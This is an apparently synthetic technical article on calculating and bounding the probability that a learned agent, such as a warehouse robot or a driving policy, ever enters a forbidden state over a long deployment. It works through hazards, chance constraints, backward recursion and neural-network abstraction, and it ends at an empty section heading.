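# Estimating the probability that a learned agent ever enters a prohibited region over a long deployment

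## The question and the quantities involved

A learned agent is one whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Its entry probability is the chance that, at least once before its deployment ends, it reaches a state or produces an effect that its operators have forbidden. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error) study this probability under several names, mostly for robots and vehicles.

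A warehouse robot carries shelves along aisles where people also walk, and its operators forbid any contact with a person. Its controller sets a new speed and direction ten times a second, or a million times in about 28 hours of driving. If the chance of contact at each decision is one in a million, given no contact so far, someone watching the robot for an hour will very probably see no contact, but the chance of at least one in the million decisions is about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to a software agent that runs commands on a company's servers and must never delete the customer database, with each command counted as a decision.

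### Agent and environment as one random process

A state describes the situation at one step, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and where the people near it are. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent might take in each state. The environment is everything that turns a state and an action into the next state.

Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, the policy and its environment can be combined into a single random process that moves from state to state, called the closed-loop system. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) calculates the probability of moving from state s to state s′ by adding up the probabilities of all the actions that lead from s to s′. In that paper's model, all the randomness comes from the policy. If the environment is also random, one multiplies the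 probability of each action by the probability that it leads to s′ before adding.

Most calculations in this field require the closed-loop system to have the Markov property, meaning that once the present state is known, past states don't help predict the next one. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) assume that the environment has this property, as the standard model of reinforcement learning does. If the policy also depends only on the present state, the closed-loop system has the property too. Whether the property holds depends on how the state is defined. If a robot's state includes only its position, the property fails, because the last two positions together reveal the robot's speed, which helps predict the next position.

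The prohibited region, U, is the set of states that the agent must never enter. Many papers instead describe its complement, a safe set that the agent must never leave. An effect such as a deleted database also fits the definition if the state includes a record of it.

Let the agent start at step 0, outside U. The entry time, τ, is the first step at which the agent is in U, and it is infinite if the agent never gets there. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), a work on machines steered by neural networks, has the same definition. For a deployment of H steps, the horizon, three quantities follow:

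- the entry probability, F(H) = P(τ ≤ H);
- the survival probability, S(H) = 1 − F(H);
- the hazard at step t, h_t = P(τ = t | τ ≥ t), which is the probability of entering U at step t given that the agent has not entered it before.

The warehouse robot has a constant hazard of 0.000001 and an F(1,000,000) of 0.63. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls F(H) the "T-step exit probability", and Bacci and Parker describe it as the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls a limit on F(H) a "joint chance constraint".

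Analysts usually make U absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves U once it enters, even where the real agent could. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, with the example of a two-legged robot that falls over. The change doesn't affect F(H), which depends only on the first entry. In the altered process, the agent has entered U by step H exactly when it is in U at step H, so we can check the state at that step instead of the whole trajectory.

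### Entry, occupancy and discounted cost

Much work on safe reinforcement learning reports or limits something other than F(H). Common substitutes are the probability of being in U at a given step, the average share of time spent in U (its occupancy), and a discounted sum of violations. The discounted sum gives a step in U that lies t steps in the future a weight of γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

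Two agents show how far these can be from F(H). Both run for 1,000 steps, and both can leave U after entering it.

- Agent 1 spends the entire run in U in one run out of 100, and never enters U in the other 99.
- Agent 2 spends ten consecutive steps in U in every run, at a place drawn at random from the run's 100 blocks of ten.

| | In U at any given step | Average share of time in U | Expected discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | F(1000) |
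|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1% | 1% | 1.00 | 1% |
| Agent 2 | 1% | 1% | 1.00 | 100% |

Each substitute measure gives the same value for both agents, but Agent 2 is a hundred times as likely to enter U. If U is contact with a person, Agent 2 hits someone in every run, while Agent 1 does so in about one run in a hundred.

The quantities are still related. F(H) is at least the probability of being in U at any single step, and at most the expected number of steps in U. The upper limit follows from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two kinds of safety requirement. For Agent 1, F(H) equals the lower limit. For both agents the upper limit is 10, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

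A low occupancy is necessary for a low entry probability but, as Paternain and colleagues point out, not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the limit is tight enough. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) divides the tolerated entry probability by the number of steps. To guarantee an F(1000) of at most 1%, the average share of time in U must then stay below 0.001%. This test is safe but severe. Agent 1 fails it by a factor of a thousand, although its F(1000) is 1%. Without the tightening, as Chen and colleagues note, a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost even if every trajectory contains a violation, and for a self-driving car a single collision is too many.

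The discounted sum needs more care, because it comes in two versions. If the cost falls due at every step in U, the sum measures a discounted occupancy, as in the table. Wagener and colleagues use the other version. They make U absorbing and charge the cost once, at the moment of entry, so that the expected discounted cost is the average of γ raised to the power τ. Written in terms of the entry probability, this is

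(1 − γ) × [F(0) + γF(1) + γ²F(2) + …],

a weighted average of the entry probabilities for all horizons, with most of the weight on the short ones. Without discounting, the one-off cost up to step H has F(H) itself as its expected value, so counting costs is harmless when each run can incur only one and the horizon is the right one.

The discount can also be read as a chance that the deployment ends. Paternain and colleagues remark that a discounted sum equals an undiscounted one over a deployment that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that deployment lasts about 100 steps on average, or roughly ten seconds for the warehouse robot. The robot's discounted entry cost is then about 0.0001, while its F(1,000,000) is 0.63. Both numbers are correct, but they cover deployments of very different lengths. Paternain and colleagues also derive a guarantee up to a chosen step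 T from the version that counts every step in U: the expected sum must stay below the tolerated probability times γ to the power T. For γ = 0.99, T = 1000 and a tolerance of 1%, that limit is about 0.0000004. For a million steps, it is too close to zero for any experiment to check.

Researchers report the substitutes mainly because they are easier to use in training. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by estimating how its expected total reward changes with its parameters, and the same method works directly for a cost that adds up step by step. The probability of ever entering U does not add up in this way. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists more than twenty algorithms for limits on expected cumulative cost and four for limits on the entry probability. The gap may be closing. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress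 that a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost, and they extend a training method to cover both. They used it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the practical version does not meet some assumptions of their theory.

None of these reasons applies when the task is to assess a policy that is already fixed, because one can then count the runs in which the agent entered the prohibited region.

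### Why F(H) needs a horizon

To survive H steps the agent has to survive each of them in turn, so

S(H) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_H).

If every hazard is at least some positive number ε, then S(H) is at most (1 − ε)^H, which shrinks to zero as H grows. The agent therefore eventually enters U with probability 1, however small ε is. *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019) remarks that "any accident with positive probability is bound to happen at some point".

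The remark is a little too strong as it stands. Entry is certain if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, but a hazard that is merely positive at every step does not guarantee it. If the hazard is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the agent has an even chance of never entering U. A hazard that fades more slowly, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, still leads to certain entry. For a fixed policy in an environment that does not change, there is usually no reason for the hazard to fade like this.

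Control theorists reach the same conclusion by studying physical systems. Fochesato and colleagues consider systems subject to random disturbances at every step, such as gusts of wind. If the disturbances have a maximum size, a controller can sometimes keep the system inside its safe set forever. If they have no maximum size, as with the normal distribution that engineers commonly assume, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1, so any guarantee can cover only a finite number of steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) argues for finite horizons even when disturbances are limited in size, because a guarantee for all time cannot express different levels of risk.

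"Is the agent safe?" can therefore be answered with a probability only once someone specifies H. For the same warehouse robot, F(H) is 0.1% for a thousand steps, 1% for ten thousand and 99.3% for five million.

The alternative is to give a rate. Slides from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) describe a walking robot that settles into a steady gait, then "leaks" slowly into an absorbing state, lying on the ground. If the leak rate is r per step, the average time to a fall is 1/r steps. Provided that the process has settled and the rate stays the same, r is enough to calculate the probability of a fall over any long horizon. A robot with a constant leak rate that averages a million steps before its first fall still has a 63% chance of falling within the first million.

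### A three-state example

The warehouse robot's constant hazard is convenient and unrealistic. A slightly richer agent has a normal state A, a degraded state B and the prohibited region U. One can think of B as the condition in which the robot's estimate of its own position has drifted: it still drives, but worse. At each step the agent moves with these probabilities:

| From | to A | to B | to U |
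|---|---|---|---|
| A (normal) | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| B (degraded) | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| U (prohibited) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row makes U absorbing. The agent starts in A. What are F(100) and F(1000)?

The hazard is 0.001 in A and 0.05 in B, fifty times as high. F(100) would be 9.5% if the agent stayed in A until it entered U, and 99.4% if it stayed in B. The true value is between these and depends on how often the agent moves into B and how quickly it returns to A. A short recursion that runs backwards from U gives both answers exactly.

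### What changes when the policy is learned

The example supplies a table of transition probabilities, but nobody has such a table for a learned agent. Paternain and colleagues describe this as a defining feature of reinforcement learning, where the probability of staying safe can be evaluated only through experience. The engineers do have the policy, stored as a neural network, but they cannot read from its millions of parameters in which situations the robot will steer badly. They can, however, run it. The fraction of N independent runs of H steps that enter the prohibited region is an unbiased estimate of F(H), meaning that it is right on average. Any single estimate may be far off, especially when entries are rare.

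Bacci and Parker instead analyse the trained network directly, which requires a model of the environment. They group similar states together and calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps. They report that a network trained in this way can assign very different probabilities to the same action in different states, so a group of states has a range of probabilities for each action. With a naive grouping, these ranges were so wide that the bounds were too high to be useful, and they had to split the groups repeatedly.

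The same unevenness matters for anyone who only watches the agent run. A learned policy may perform very well in situations that were common in training and poorly in a few that were rare, so its hazard depends on the situation. An average over the states it usually visits is therefore a poor guide to its risk in a deployment that takes it elsewhere. States A and B simplify this to two levels of risk, whereas a real agent has many.

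A learned policy may also have memory, either in its network's internal variables or in a written record of what it has done. It can then behave differently on two visits to what looks like the same state, so the Markov property fails unless the state includes the memory.

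## Splitting the risk of a whole deployment into steps

The probability of surviving a whole deployment is a product over its steps, S(H) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_H). This follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h_t) for each step, starting from S(0) = 1.

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for every process. The steps need not be independent, and the closed-loop system need not have the Markov property, because each hazard is conditional on survival so far and includes any influence the past has on the next step. The rule therefore applies to a robot whose brakes wear out and to an agent that keeps learning during deployment. The Markov property just makes the hazards easier to calculate.

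The difficulty is that each hazard describes a different group of runs. h_500 is the share that enter U at step 500 among the runs that survived 499 steps, and those survivors are not a random sample of all runs. To find a hazard, one averages the chance of entering U over the states in which the survivors find themselves. In the three-state example, an agent that starts in the normal state A has a first hazard of 0.001. After one step, about 99% of the survivors are still in A and 1% are in the degraded state B, so the second hazard is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0015. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

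| Hazard at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in A | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 |
| Start in B | 0.0500 | 0.0397 | 0.0313 | 0.0247 | 0.0069 | 0.0031 |

The hazard in both rows approaches about 0.0029. Engineers who test the agent only just after it starts in A measure a hazard of 0.001. If they use that number for every step, they get an F(100) of 9.5%, which is correct only for an agent that never leaves A. A hazard of 0.0029 at every step would give 25.2%. The true value lies between the two, close to the upper one, because the hazard has almost finished rising after 20 steps. If the tests start in B, the same method overestimates F(100), because most of the initial hazard is gone after 20 steps.

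### Shortcuts and the direction of their errors

The simplest approximation assumes a constant hazard h, which gives F(H) = 1 − (1 − h)^H. This is close to 1 − e^(−hH) when h is small, and close to hH when hH is also small. If h is estimated from the first steps, the formula underestimates F(H) when the hazard later rises and overestimates it when the hazard later falls. Setting h to the average of all H hazards is much more accurate. Any remaining error is an underestimate, because the product of the per-step probabilities of avoiding the region is largest, for a given average, when they are all equal. For example, if an agent has a hazard of 0.5 at one step out of 1,000 and zero at the others, F(1000) is 50%, but the average hazard of 0.0005 gives 39%. The difference is negligible when every hazard is below 1%.

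Another shortcut takes the unconditional probability of being outside U at each of the H steps, multiplies these probabilities as if the steps were independent, and subtracts the product from 1. Agent 1, which spends one run in a hundred entirely inside U, is outside U with probability 99% at each of its 1,000 steps. The shortcut therefore gives an entry probability of 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, while the true value is 1%. Steps in U usually come in clusters, which makes the shortcut overestimate the entry probability. It underestimates the probability when a step in U makes other steps in U less likely. For example, an agent that spends exactly one randomly chosen step of every 100-step run in U always enters, but the shortcut gives 63%.

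The survey by Wachi and colleagues uses a product of this kind to define a constraint that requires safety with probability 1 at every step. The product causes no error there, because it equals 1 only if every factor does, and in that case F(H) is zero however the steps depend on each other.

F(H) is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in U at each step (Boole's inequality), regardless of how the steps depend on each other. This sum is the expected number of steps in U, which equals F(H) multiplied by the average number of steps that a run spends in U if it enters. If each such run makes one visit lasting ten steps, the bound is ten times F(H).

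If U is absorbing, this bound is far too loose, because a run that enters U is then counted at every remaining step. For the warehouse robot, whose hazard is one in a million per step, F(10,000) is about 1%, but the sum for the absorbing version is about 50. Adding up the probabilities of first entry, P(τ = t), instead of the probabilities of being in U avoids this. A run can have only one first entry, so these probabilities add up to exactly F(H). Adding the hazards gives an upper bound on F(H) that is nearly exact when the total is small. For the same 10,000 steps, the hazards add up to 1% and F(H) is 0.995%.

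### Dividing a risk budget among the steps

Engineers often choose a tolerated F(H) first, then use Boole's inequality to divide it among the steps. If the warehouse operators tolerate a 1% risk over a million steps, an equal division allows a risk of one in a hundred million per step.

How severe this is depends on what the budget limits. If it limits the hazard, it is only slightly stricter than necessary, because a constant hazard that gives an F(1,000,000) of exactly 1% is 1.005 × 10⁻⁸, half a percent above the budget. If it limits the probability of being in U, it is much stricter when the agent stays there for several steps. With visits of ten steps, an agent whose F(1,000,000) is exactly 1% is in U with a probability of about 10⁻⁷ at a typical step, ten times the budget. To comply, it would have to reduce its F(1,000,000) to 0.1%.

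The shares can be unequal. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) gives the general rule that any division works as long as the shares add up to no more than the total. Suppose that 10,000 of the robot's million steps fall at busy crossings. The operators could reserve half the budget for those steps, allowing a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at each of them and about 5 × 10⁻⁹ at each of the others. The total is still 1%, but the robot no longer has to meet the same safety limit at a busy crossing as in an empty aisle.

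### Constraints on the whole deployment

A joint chance constraint limits F(H) directly, without dividing the risk among steps, whereas a stage-wise constraint limits the probability of being in U at each step separately. Joint constraints are awkward to handle because whether a run has met the requirement depends on its whole history. Standard dynamic programming, which plans backwards from the last step, assumes that the present state contains everything relevant. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, make that assumption hold by adding one binary variable to the state. It starts at 1, drops to 0 when the system leaves the safe set, and stays there. Its expected value at the end is S(H). Like making U absorbing, this records any entry into U permanently, but it lets the physical system keep moving.

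If a policy satisfies the joint constraint, its F(H) is within the limit. However, Schmid and colleagues show that an optimal policy may consist of a random choice, made once before the start, between two fixed policies. If the limit is 1%, one of them may have an F(H) of 0.2% and the other 1.8%, and a deployment that draws the riskier one exceeds the limit for its whole length. An optimiser will also use the permitted risk if that improves the objective. Schmid and colleagues warn that when every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the optimal policy may favour actions that are likely to violate safety.

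Their method needs a known model of the system, which reinforcement learning does not have. According to Wachi and colleagues, most work on joint constraints relies on approximations or strong assumptions. In a 2015 paper on planning for robotic space exploration, Ono, Pavone and colleagues replaced the joint constraint with Boole's sum, which has the same additive form as an ordinary cost. If the sum stays below the limit, so does F(H), but F(H) may be far below the limit even when the sum exceeds it.

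In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020) measured how much reward this caution can sacrifice. They trained simulated cars to follow another car closely while keeping a gap of more than two metres for 80 steps of a tenth of a second, and required a success probability of 90%. A method that limited Boole's sum produced a policy that was safe in 99.72% of runs, so it failed in only 0.28% when 10% was allowed, and it earned a reward of 31.8. Their own method was safe in 90.28% of runs and earned 50.2. It simulates 8,192 runs in each round of training and lowers the expected cost only while the proportion of safe runs is below the target.

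Boole's inequality does not explain all of the difference, because the new method also had a model of the cars to learn from and the older one did not. When Peng and colleagues required 99.9%, the older method reached only 99.43%. If it had kept Boole's sum below 0.1%, the result would have been at least 99.9%, so its training had failed to meet the constraint. A guarantee that depends on a constraint can't be relied on until someone has checked that the trained policy satisfies that constraint.

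The averaged constraint of Paternain and colleagues is Boole's sum divided by the number of steps, so it guarantees a limit on F(H) only if the tolerance is divided in the same way. To ensure that a suitable policy exists, their theorem also assumes that some policy has an entry probability no greater than the tolerance divided by the number of steps. This is a demanding condition, since a tolerance of 1% over a million steps requires an F(1,000,000) of at most about 10⁻⁸. It is sufficient but not necessary, because a policy with an F(H) of 1% and visits of a single step would also satisfy the averaged constraint, though there is no guarantee of finding one. As described earlier, the guarantee in the discounted version ends at a chosen step, and satisfying the constraint gives no useful bound beyond it.

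### Training on the product of safety indicators

S(H), the probability that every state of a run is safe, equals the average over runs of a product in which each step contributes 1 if the agent is outside U and 0 if it is inside. Training a policy on S(H) requires its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that S(H) rises fastest. The jump from 1 to 0 cannot be differentiated. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the jump with a steep smooth curve and differentiates the product through a model of the environment. The resulting gradient approaches the true one as the curve becomes steeper.

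Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exact expression that needs no model. With G equal to 1 for a run that is safe throughout and 0 for any other, the gradient of S(H) is the average of

G × [∇ log π(a_0 | s_0) + ∇ log π(a_1 | s_1) + … + ∇ log π(a_(H−1) | s_(H−1))],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Each term in the brackets is the change in parameters that would make the chosen action more likely. A safe run thus reinforces all its actions, and a run that enters U reinforces none, not even the sensible ones it took before the mistake.

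That all-or-nothing credit is also the method's weakness. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that the estimated gradient is correct on average but varies so much over long runs that training sometimes fails altogether. This problem gets worse as agents get safer. The terms in brackets average zero over all runs, so the gradient equals the negative of the same average taken over the runs that enter U. If F(H) is 0.1%, only about one run in a thousand contributes to that average.

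Chen and Paternain compromise by multiplying the indicators over a sliding window and adding up the products. One-step windows give Boole's sum, and a window as long as the run gives the exact joint constraint. For every window length, they prove a threshold that keeps F(H) within the limit, but the thresholds for intermediate lengths can be stricter than those at either extreme. In a 100-step run with one ten-step visit to U in the middle, Boole's sum counts the visit ten times and the joint constraint counts it once, but 50-step windows count it 51 times because every window overlaps it. The algorithm they use avoids this problem because the windows only shape the reward, and the share of completely safe runs determines the weight on safety. In six simulated tasks with a ball and a car, they report a better trade-off between reward and safety than with either extreme.

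Meeting a direct constraint limits F(H) itself for the horizon, starting states and environment used in training, but not for longer deployments. If an agent has an F(100) of 1% and runs a hundred independent episodes in a row, it has a 63% probability of entering U at least once.

### Survival to a random time

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a random one, T, which equals t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. Its constraint requires the agent to survive until T with at least a chosen probability ρ. The paper describes this constraint as a geometric average of survival over time, rather than a limit at each moment.

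Suppose first that "surviving" means staying out of U. Because F never decreases as the horizon grows, a satisfied constraint implies that

F(H) ≤ (1 − ρ) / γ^H.

With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.99, this limits F(100) to 2.7%. From step 459 on, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer limits F. An agent that stays out of U for 458 steps and enters it with certainty at step 459, which is 46 seconds into driving for the warehouse robot, satisfies the constraint.

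The method allows a looser definition of survival, which further weakens the link to F(H). At each step, a formula converts a violation of size c into a probability of continuing, such as e^(−λc). Milosevic and colleagues stress that failing to continue is an event within the model, not a physical failure. If every step in U counts as a violation of size 1 and λ is 0.1, the agent "survives" a one-step visit to U with probability 90%, so the model may count only about a tenth of the real entries. The limit on F(H) then becomes about ten times looser. The looser definition suits the paper's main application, a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, where violations such as excessive joint torque are signs of a deteriorating gait and no single one is disastrous. For contact with a person, the probability of continuing inside U would have to be zero.

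### Learning to survive with a mentor

A budget of one in a hundred million per step is hard to meet for a fixed policy, since there is little reason to expect its hazard to fall over time. An agent that keeps learning could do better if it can learn without trying the fatal actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse an agent that may consult a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who demonstrates one. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule, the product of the payoffs is the agent's probability of surviving all T rounds. The agent never sees these payoffs; as Plaut and colleagues note, in real life one observes whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely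 it was.

They measure success by regret, the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. They assume that reusing the mentor's action from a similar input lowers the survival probability by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Their first result is that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means that the mentor survives for certain and the agent almost certainly doesn't. The proof divides the possible inputs into sections and chooses the safe action in each section independently, so that advice in one section is useless in the others. With T sections, each is so narrow that a wrong action carries a risk of at most L/(2T), and even an agent that errs in every round survives with a probability of about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. Mistakes are riskier when the sections are fewer and wider. If the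 number of sections grows more slowly than T but faster than the number of questions, the agent has to guess in most sections, and its survival probability falls to zero. The total risk therefore stays fixed if the risk per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the long run if the risk per round shrinks more slowly.

The second result is positive: if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, there is an algorithm for which both the regret and the fraction of rounds with questions approach zero. The class must have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how many patterns of behaviour a class can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be sufficiently random. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks for help when an input is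 far from every input on which the mentor has recommended the action the algorithm is about to take.

The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions that describe an input. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). When T is a million rounds, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000 for n = 1, and about 0.5 and 720,000 for n = 10. These values are not forecasts, but they suggest that with realistic inputs the agent would have to run for a very long time before it became both safe and independent.

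If regret is small, the agent's probability of entering the prohibited region is at most slightly above the mentor's, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. They also distinguish their result from earlier work in which only the average risk per round goes to zero. If each of T rounds carries a risk of 1 divided by the square root of T, the average risk goes to zero as T grows, but over a million rounds the risk is 0.001 per round and the agent is almost certain to enter the region.

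A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the positive result to any learning method that meets certain conditions. It also proves that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments where some actions cannot be undone, without knowing the environment in advance or ever restarting.

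## Computing the entry probability backwards from the prohibited region

A hazard is awkward to calculate because it is an average over the survivors' states. If the closed-loop system has the Markov property, one can work backwards from the prohibited region U instead of following the survivors. Let F_k(x) be the probability that an agent now in state x enters U within the next k steps.

With no steps left, F_0(x) is 1 if x is in U and 0 if it is not. With k + 1 steps left, an agent outside U moves to some next state x′ and then has k steps left. F_(k+1)(x) is therefore

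- 1 if x is in U;
- otherwise the average of F_k(x′) over the possible next states, each weighted by its probability.

After H rounds, the value at the starting state is F(H). States in U keep the value 1 in every round, which has the same effect as making U absorbing.

Bacci and Parker use this recursion for systems in which each state has a finite number of possible successors, so the average is an ordinary sum. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives the version for continuous states such as positions and speeds, where the average becomes an integral. In general, nobody can compute the continuous version exactly, because it needs a separate calculation for each of infinitely many states, so every practical method approximates it.

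The recursion can also find the safest policy if one replaces the average under the agent's own policy with the lowest average that any action can achieve. The result is then the lowest F(H) that any policy can achieve. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, under some continuity conditions, a policy that assigns one action to each state and step reaches this minimum. Schmid and colleagues found that some optimal solutions choose randomly between two policies, but this is useful only when the agent has another objective besides safety.

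### The three-state example solved

For the agent with a normal state A and a degraded state B, the recursion consists of two lines:

F_(k+1)(A) = 0.989 F_k(A) + 0.010 F_k(B) + 0.001

F_(k+1)(B) = 0.20 F_k(A) + 0.75 F_k(B) + 0.05

Both values start at zero. Repeating the two lines gives:

| Steps k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in A | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 | 0.022 | 0.247 | 0.945 |
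| Start in B | 0.0500 | 0.0877 | 0.1163 | 0.199 | 0.390 | 0.956 |

For an agent that starts in A, F(100) is about 0.25 and F(1000) is about 0.945. The hazard of A alone would give 0.095 and 0.63.

Let Q be the part of the transition table that covers moves among A and B, with the rows (0.989, 0.010) and (0.20, 0.75). The matrix power Q^t gives the probabilities of being in A or B after t steps without having entered U. Adding these probabilities over all t gives the expected number of steps the agent spends in each state before it enters U. The sum I + Q + Q² + …, where I is the identity matrix, equals (I − Q)^(−1), which is called the fundamental matrix. The first two columns of figures below show this matrix, and each of its rows adds up to the mean entry time from that row's starting state.

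| | Steps in A | Steps in B | Mean entry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in A | 333.3 | 13.3 | 346.7 |
| Start in B | 266.7 | 14.7 | 281.3 |

If A's hazard applied throughout, the mean entry time would be 1,000 steps instead of 347. The matrix also gives the share of entries that come from each state. An agent that starts in A spends an expected 333.3 steps there at a hazard of 0.001, which accounts for a third of all entries. It spends an expected 13.3 steps in B at a hazard of 0.05, which accounts for the other two thirds, even though B takes up less than 4% of its time. Halving the chance of drifting from A into B would raise the mean entry time to 510 steps, while halving the hazard in A would raise it only to 416.

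Half of the runs that start in A have entered U by step 241, well before the mean entry time. For long horizons, the important quantity is the rate at which the survival probability decays, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of Q.

### How errors in the model accumulate

The recursion is exact only for the transition probabilities used in it. For a learned agent, these are estimated from data or a simulator, so they are slightly wrong. Suppose that, from every state, the model's distribution over next states is within e of the true one in total variation distance, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most e.

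Let D_k be the largest error in F_k over all states. In the next round, averaging with the wrong probabilities changes the result by at most e, because every value of F_k lies between 0 and 1. The errors already in F_k add at most D_k. Hence D_(k+1) is at most D_k + e, and since D_0 is zero, F(H) is wrong by at most H × e.

With e = 0.000001 and H = 100,000, the bound is 0.1. The actual error can come very close to this. Suppose the warehouse robot's true hazard is one in a million per step and its simulator contains no contacts. The simulator is then wrong by one in a million at each step, but it gives an F(100,000) of zero when the true value is 9.5%. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1% over a million steps, the engineers would need an e of 10⁻⁹.

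Errors of equal size can have very different effects. In the three-state example, moving 0.001 of probability from "stay in A" to "enter U" raises F(100) from 24.7% to 31.7%, while moving the same amount to "drift into B" raises it only to 26.0%. The bound H·e is ten percentage points in both cases. The probabilities of transitions directly into U therefore need the most careful measurement, and these transitions are usually also the rarest in the data.

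The same accumulation affects approximations that don't involve data. A common one divides a continuous state space into cells and represents each cell by a single point. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, its error generally grows linearly with time, so a longer horizon needs a finer grid.

### Bounding a neural policy by grouping its states

To prove an upper bound on F(H), one must use approximations that never underestimate the entry probability. Interval abstraction does this by dividing the states into a finite number of regions and replacing each transition probability between regions with a range wide enough to cover every state in the starting region. The recursion then uses the probabilities within these ranges that make entry most likely. It finds them quickly by ranking the regions by their current entry probability, giving the riskiest as much probability as its range allows,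 and continuing down the ranking, always reserving enough probability to give the remaining regions their minimums.

Suppose the engineers in the three-state example know only that the probability of drifting from A to B is between 0.005 and 0.015, and that the probability of entering U from A is between 0.0005 and 0.0015. The least favourable values give an F(100) of 34.2% and the most favourable give 13.4%. The exact figure is 24.7%, but the engineers could not claim an upper bound below 34.2%.

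For a neural policy, someone has to extract the ranges from the network. Bacci and Parker do it as follows.

1. They begin with a region that contains all the starting states. Its shape is a rectangle, an octagon or some other polyhedron with flat sides.
2. They find the highest and lowest score that the network gives to each action anywhere in the region. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which output the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Linear inequalities and on-off variables describe such a network exactly, so a standard optimisation program can find the extremes. From the scores they calculate a range for the probability of each action.
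3. If a range is wider than a chosen threshold, they cut the region in two. They sample 1,000 points in the region and place the cut where it best separates the points at which the policy is likely to choose an action from those at which it is not. They repeat this until all the ranges are narrow enough.
4. For every piece and every action, they calculate a new region that contains all possible next states. They treat the new regions in the same way until they have covered k steps.
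5. They count a region as prohibited if it contains even one prohibited state, and run the recursion backwards with the least favourable choices.

For any starting state, the result is at least as high as the true entry probability, but computing it was slow. In 2022, a three-hour limit on an ordinary four-core computer typically allowed horizons of at most 20 steps for a paddle keeping a ball bouncing, seven for a car following another car, and six for balancing a pole upright. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. Most of the computing time went into building the regions rather than the recursion.

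The bounds also varied greatly with the shape of the regions. For the ball with a wide range of starting states, the analysis with octagons proved that the ball never stops within 20 steps, so the true entry probability is zero. With rectangles, the bound was 0.63 when the program merged new regions into older ones to save time, and 0.006 when it did not. For the car, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings. An upper bound of 0.62 from such an analysis is weak evidence that a policy is dangerous, because the looseness of the abstraction may account for nearly all of it.

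### Removing the time limit

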